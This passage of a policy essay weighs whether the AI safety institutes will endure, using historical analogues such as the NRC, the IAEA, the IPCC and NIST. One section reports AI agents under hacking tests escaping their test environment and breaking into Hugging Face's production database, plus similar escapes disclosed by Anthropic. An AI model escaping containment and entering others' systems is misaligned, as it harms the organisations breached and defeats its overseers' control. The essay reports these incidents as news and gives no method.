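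The best evidence for the reply comes from regulators that acted before the law changed. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after Three Mile Island, and the Aeronautics Branch took a type of airliner out of passenger service within weeks of the crash that killed Knute Rockne. But both were using powers they already had. An institute that found a dangerous model could warn the developer and the government, but would then have to wait for one of them to act. So a crisis speeds up action much more when an agency already has authority, and the sceptic is mostly right about the institutes' legal powers. The institutes can still build technical skill without a new law, and the British institute built most of its skill that way in three years.

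### Is the Hugging Face break-in a focusing event?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers, and reached its production database. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

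An incident counts as a focusing event only if it changes an agency. By early December these incidents had not changed either institute's powers, but it is too soon to conclude that they won't. Four and a half months had passed since OpenAI disclosed the break-in. At the same point after Three Mile Island, the Kemeny commission had not yet reported, and none of the other three crises in the table had led to a new law by that point. The lack of deaths doesn't rule out reform, since nobody died at Three Mile Island either.

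Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to maintain the ability to shut these systems down and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day.

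The bill might not have applied to the break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The reforms with the best record in the older agencies' histories closed the gap that an accident had exposed, but this bill, as introduced, would leave the gap open. It was still in committee in late November.

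A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety. One of its chairs cited the July break-in and Anthropic's disclosures as reasons for founding it, according to Smalley (2026) in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*. By then, the only general agreement to come out of Washington was the voluntary accord that Trump and leading technology executives had signed in September.

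This activity had another cause besides the break-in. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly about the dangers of AI. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew about talks on a bipartisan Senate bill said his resignation was its main motive. Historians may find it as hard to separate the effects of these two events as to separate those of Senator Cutting's death and the airmail scandal.

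The November elections made a law more likely. Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But a Senate minority can usually block a bill with fewer than 60 votes, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and there was still no consensus on what a bill should contain, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

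The British government also promised more than it had done. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said ministers would legislate "wherever necessary" and look at how companies and public services report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, replied that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester compact", for the G20 summit in November 2027.

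If the G20 leaders signed it then, it would come 16 months after the break-in, a shorter interval than any in the table. But a compact might not be legally binding, and The Straits Times reported that Burnham himself acknowledged the world could not wait until the summit to act.

Even a successful reform might not strengthen the institutes much. After Three Mile Island, the NRC itself received new duties and a stronger chairman. By contrast, the Kill Switch Act would give its powers to the Homeland Security Department, and the British MPs want a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could halt dangerous training or block a release. The institute would supply the regulator with evidence. Developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, but under this arrangement a new body, rather than an existing institute, could gain power as the IAEA did.

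### What can nuclear history teach?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, named the IAEA as a precedent for regulating AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. Critics object that governments controlled the most dangerous nuclear technology in the 1950s, while companies now develop most AI. They add that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, and AI has had no such demonstration. Critics also commonly object that AI lacks the clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses that nuclear technology has.

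Röhrlich thinks that some of these objections rest on too simple a history. The bombings did not by themselves persuade leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and several of the people involved believed they couldn't stop it. There was also no clear line between safe and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line was, and governments had to negotiate it. Röhrlich concludes that history offers lessons but no blueprints. This is a fair warning against expecting an AI institute to become an inspectorate because the IAEA did. The IAEA's history can still be used more modestly, as one case in the year-three test.

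The objection about who owns the technology is harder to answer. The IAEA's members could accept inspections on behalf of their own nuclear industries, but an AI institute has to persuade private companies. For a British institute, most of those companies are in another country.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear controls worked best on things that inspectors could find and count, such as uranium, missiles and test explosions. AI developers produce code and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who obtains these can copy them. The American government tried and failed to stop encryption software from spreading. Vermeer concludes that controls like the nuclear ones would suit AI only if AI is very dangerous, expensive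 to develop and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor.

Genetic engineering may be a better guide to voluntary cooperation. In the 1970s, biologists worried that altered microbes might cause cancer, so they called for a pause on some experiments, which everyone seems to have observed. In 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on rules for resuming the work. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies with edited genes, violating his country's regulations. Other researchers knew about his work and did not stop it. Voluntary restraint held while the field was small and its members agreed on the risks, but failed once the tools had spread. If AI follows the same course, the institutes' agreements with a few developers may work for now but cover less of the danger as more companies build powerful models.

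Vermeer picked these four technologies because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. They are useful for finding differences, but they can't supply a base rate.

The IPCC has its own problems as a model. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that IPCC assessments take five to seven years and rely on peer-reviewed research. Much of the best evidence about AI appears outside journals or stays inside companies. Pouget and colleagues recommend a slow, broad report under the United Nations, which governments would help write as they do for the IPCC, and a faster annual report by independent scientists on the most advanced systems. They suggest the network of AI safety institutes as one possible host for the annual report, but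 worry about the network's uncertain future.

They also observe that later attempts to copy the IPCC have not had the same influence. Anyone who uses the IPCC as the only comparison is therefore choosing the most successful body of its kind.

### Testing laboratories and standards bodies

A government laboratory that tests products may be the closest match for the institutes' daily work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can buy cars from a dealer and crash them, so a manufacturer can't prevent the test. An AI institute can test a released model in much the same way, but it needs the developer's consent to test one before release, when a warning would be most useful.

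National measurement laboratories are another possible reference class, and the American center is part of one, NIST. Germany founded its laboratory in 1887, Britain in 1900 and the United States in 1901. All three still exist, although the German and American ones have changed their names. Industry depends on their measurements, and few politicians have a reason to attack them. The choice of class changes the estimate considerably.

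| Reference class | Survival as a separate body | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The four main agencies | Four of four reached fifteen | Poorly, since they are well known partly because they lasted |
| International organisations | About 91% reached ten | Poorly, since each institute belongs to one government |
| American agencies of all kinds | About 64% from three to fifteen | Fairly well for the American center, though the count leaves out many small technical units |
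| American agencies without a statute | About 55% from three to fifteen, if half of all agencies have one | Best for legal form |
| National measurement laboratories | Three of three, after more than a century | Well for NIST, less well for a small center inside it |

The last row is the most misleading if applied directly, because a laboratory can last for a century while closing many of its units. It is better evidence that the work will continue somewhere, as the biological survey's research did after its merger.

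NIST's history also includes a close precedent for the American center's troubles. By the end of 1952, staff at NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, had tested a battery additive named AD-X2 and found that it didn't work. The manufacturer complained, and in 1953 the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the bureau's director, Allen Astin. Scientists protested so strongly that Weeks gave Astin his job back within months. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then examined the bureau's tests and upheld them, and Astin stayed until 1969. He got his job back and kept it partly because outside scientists could judge his staff's work and defend it. The American AI center stopped publishing its assessments in June 2026, so outsiders would find it harder to judge its work and defend its next director.
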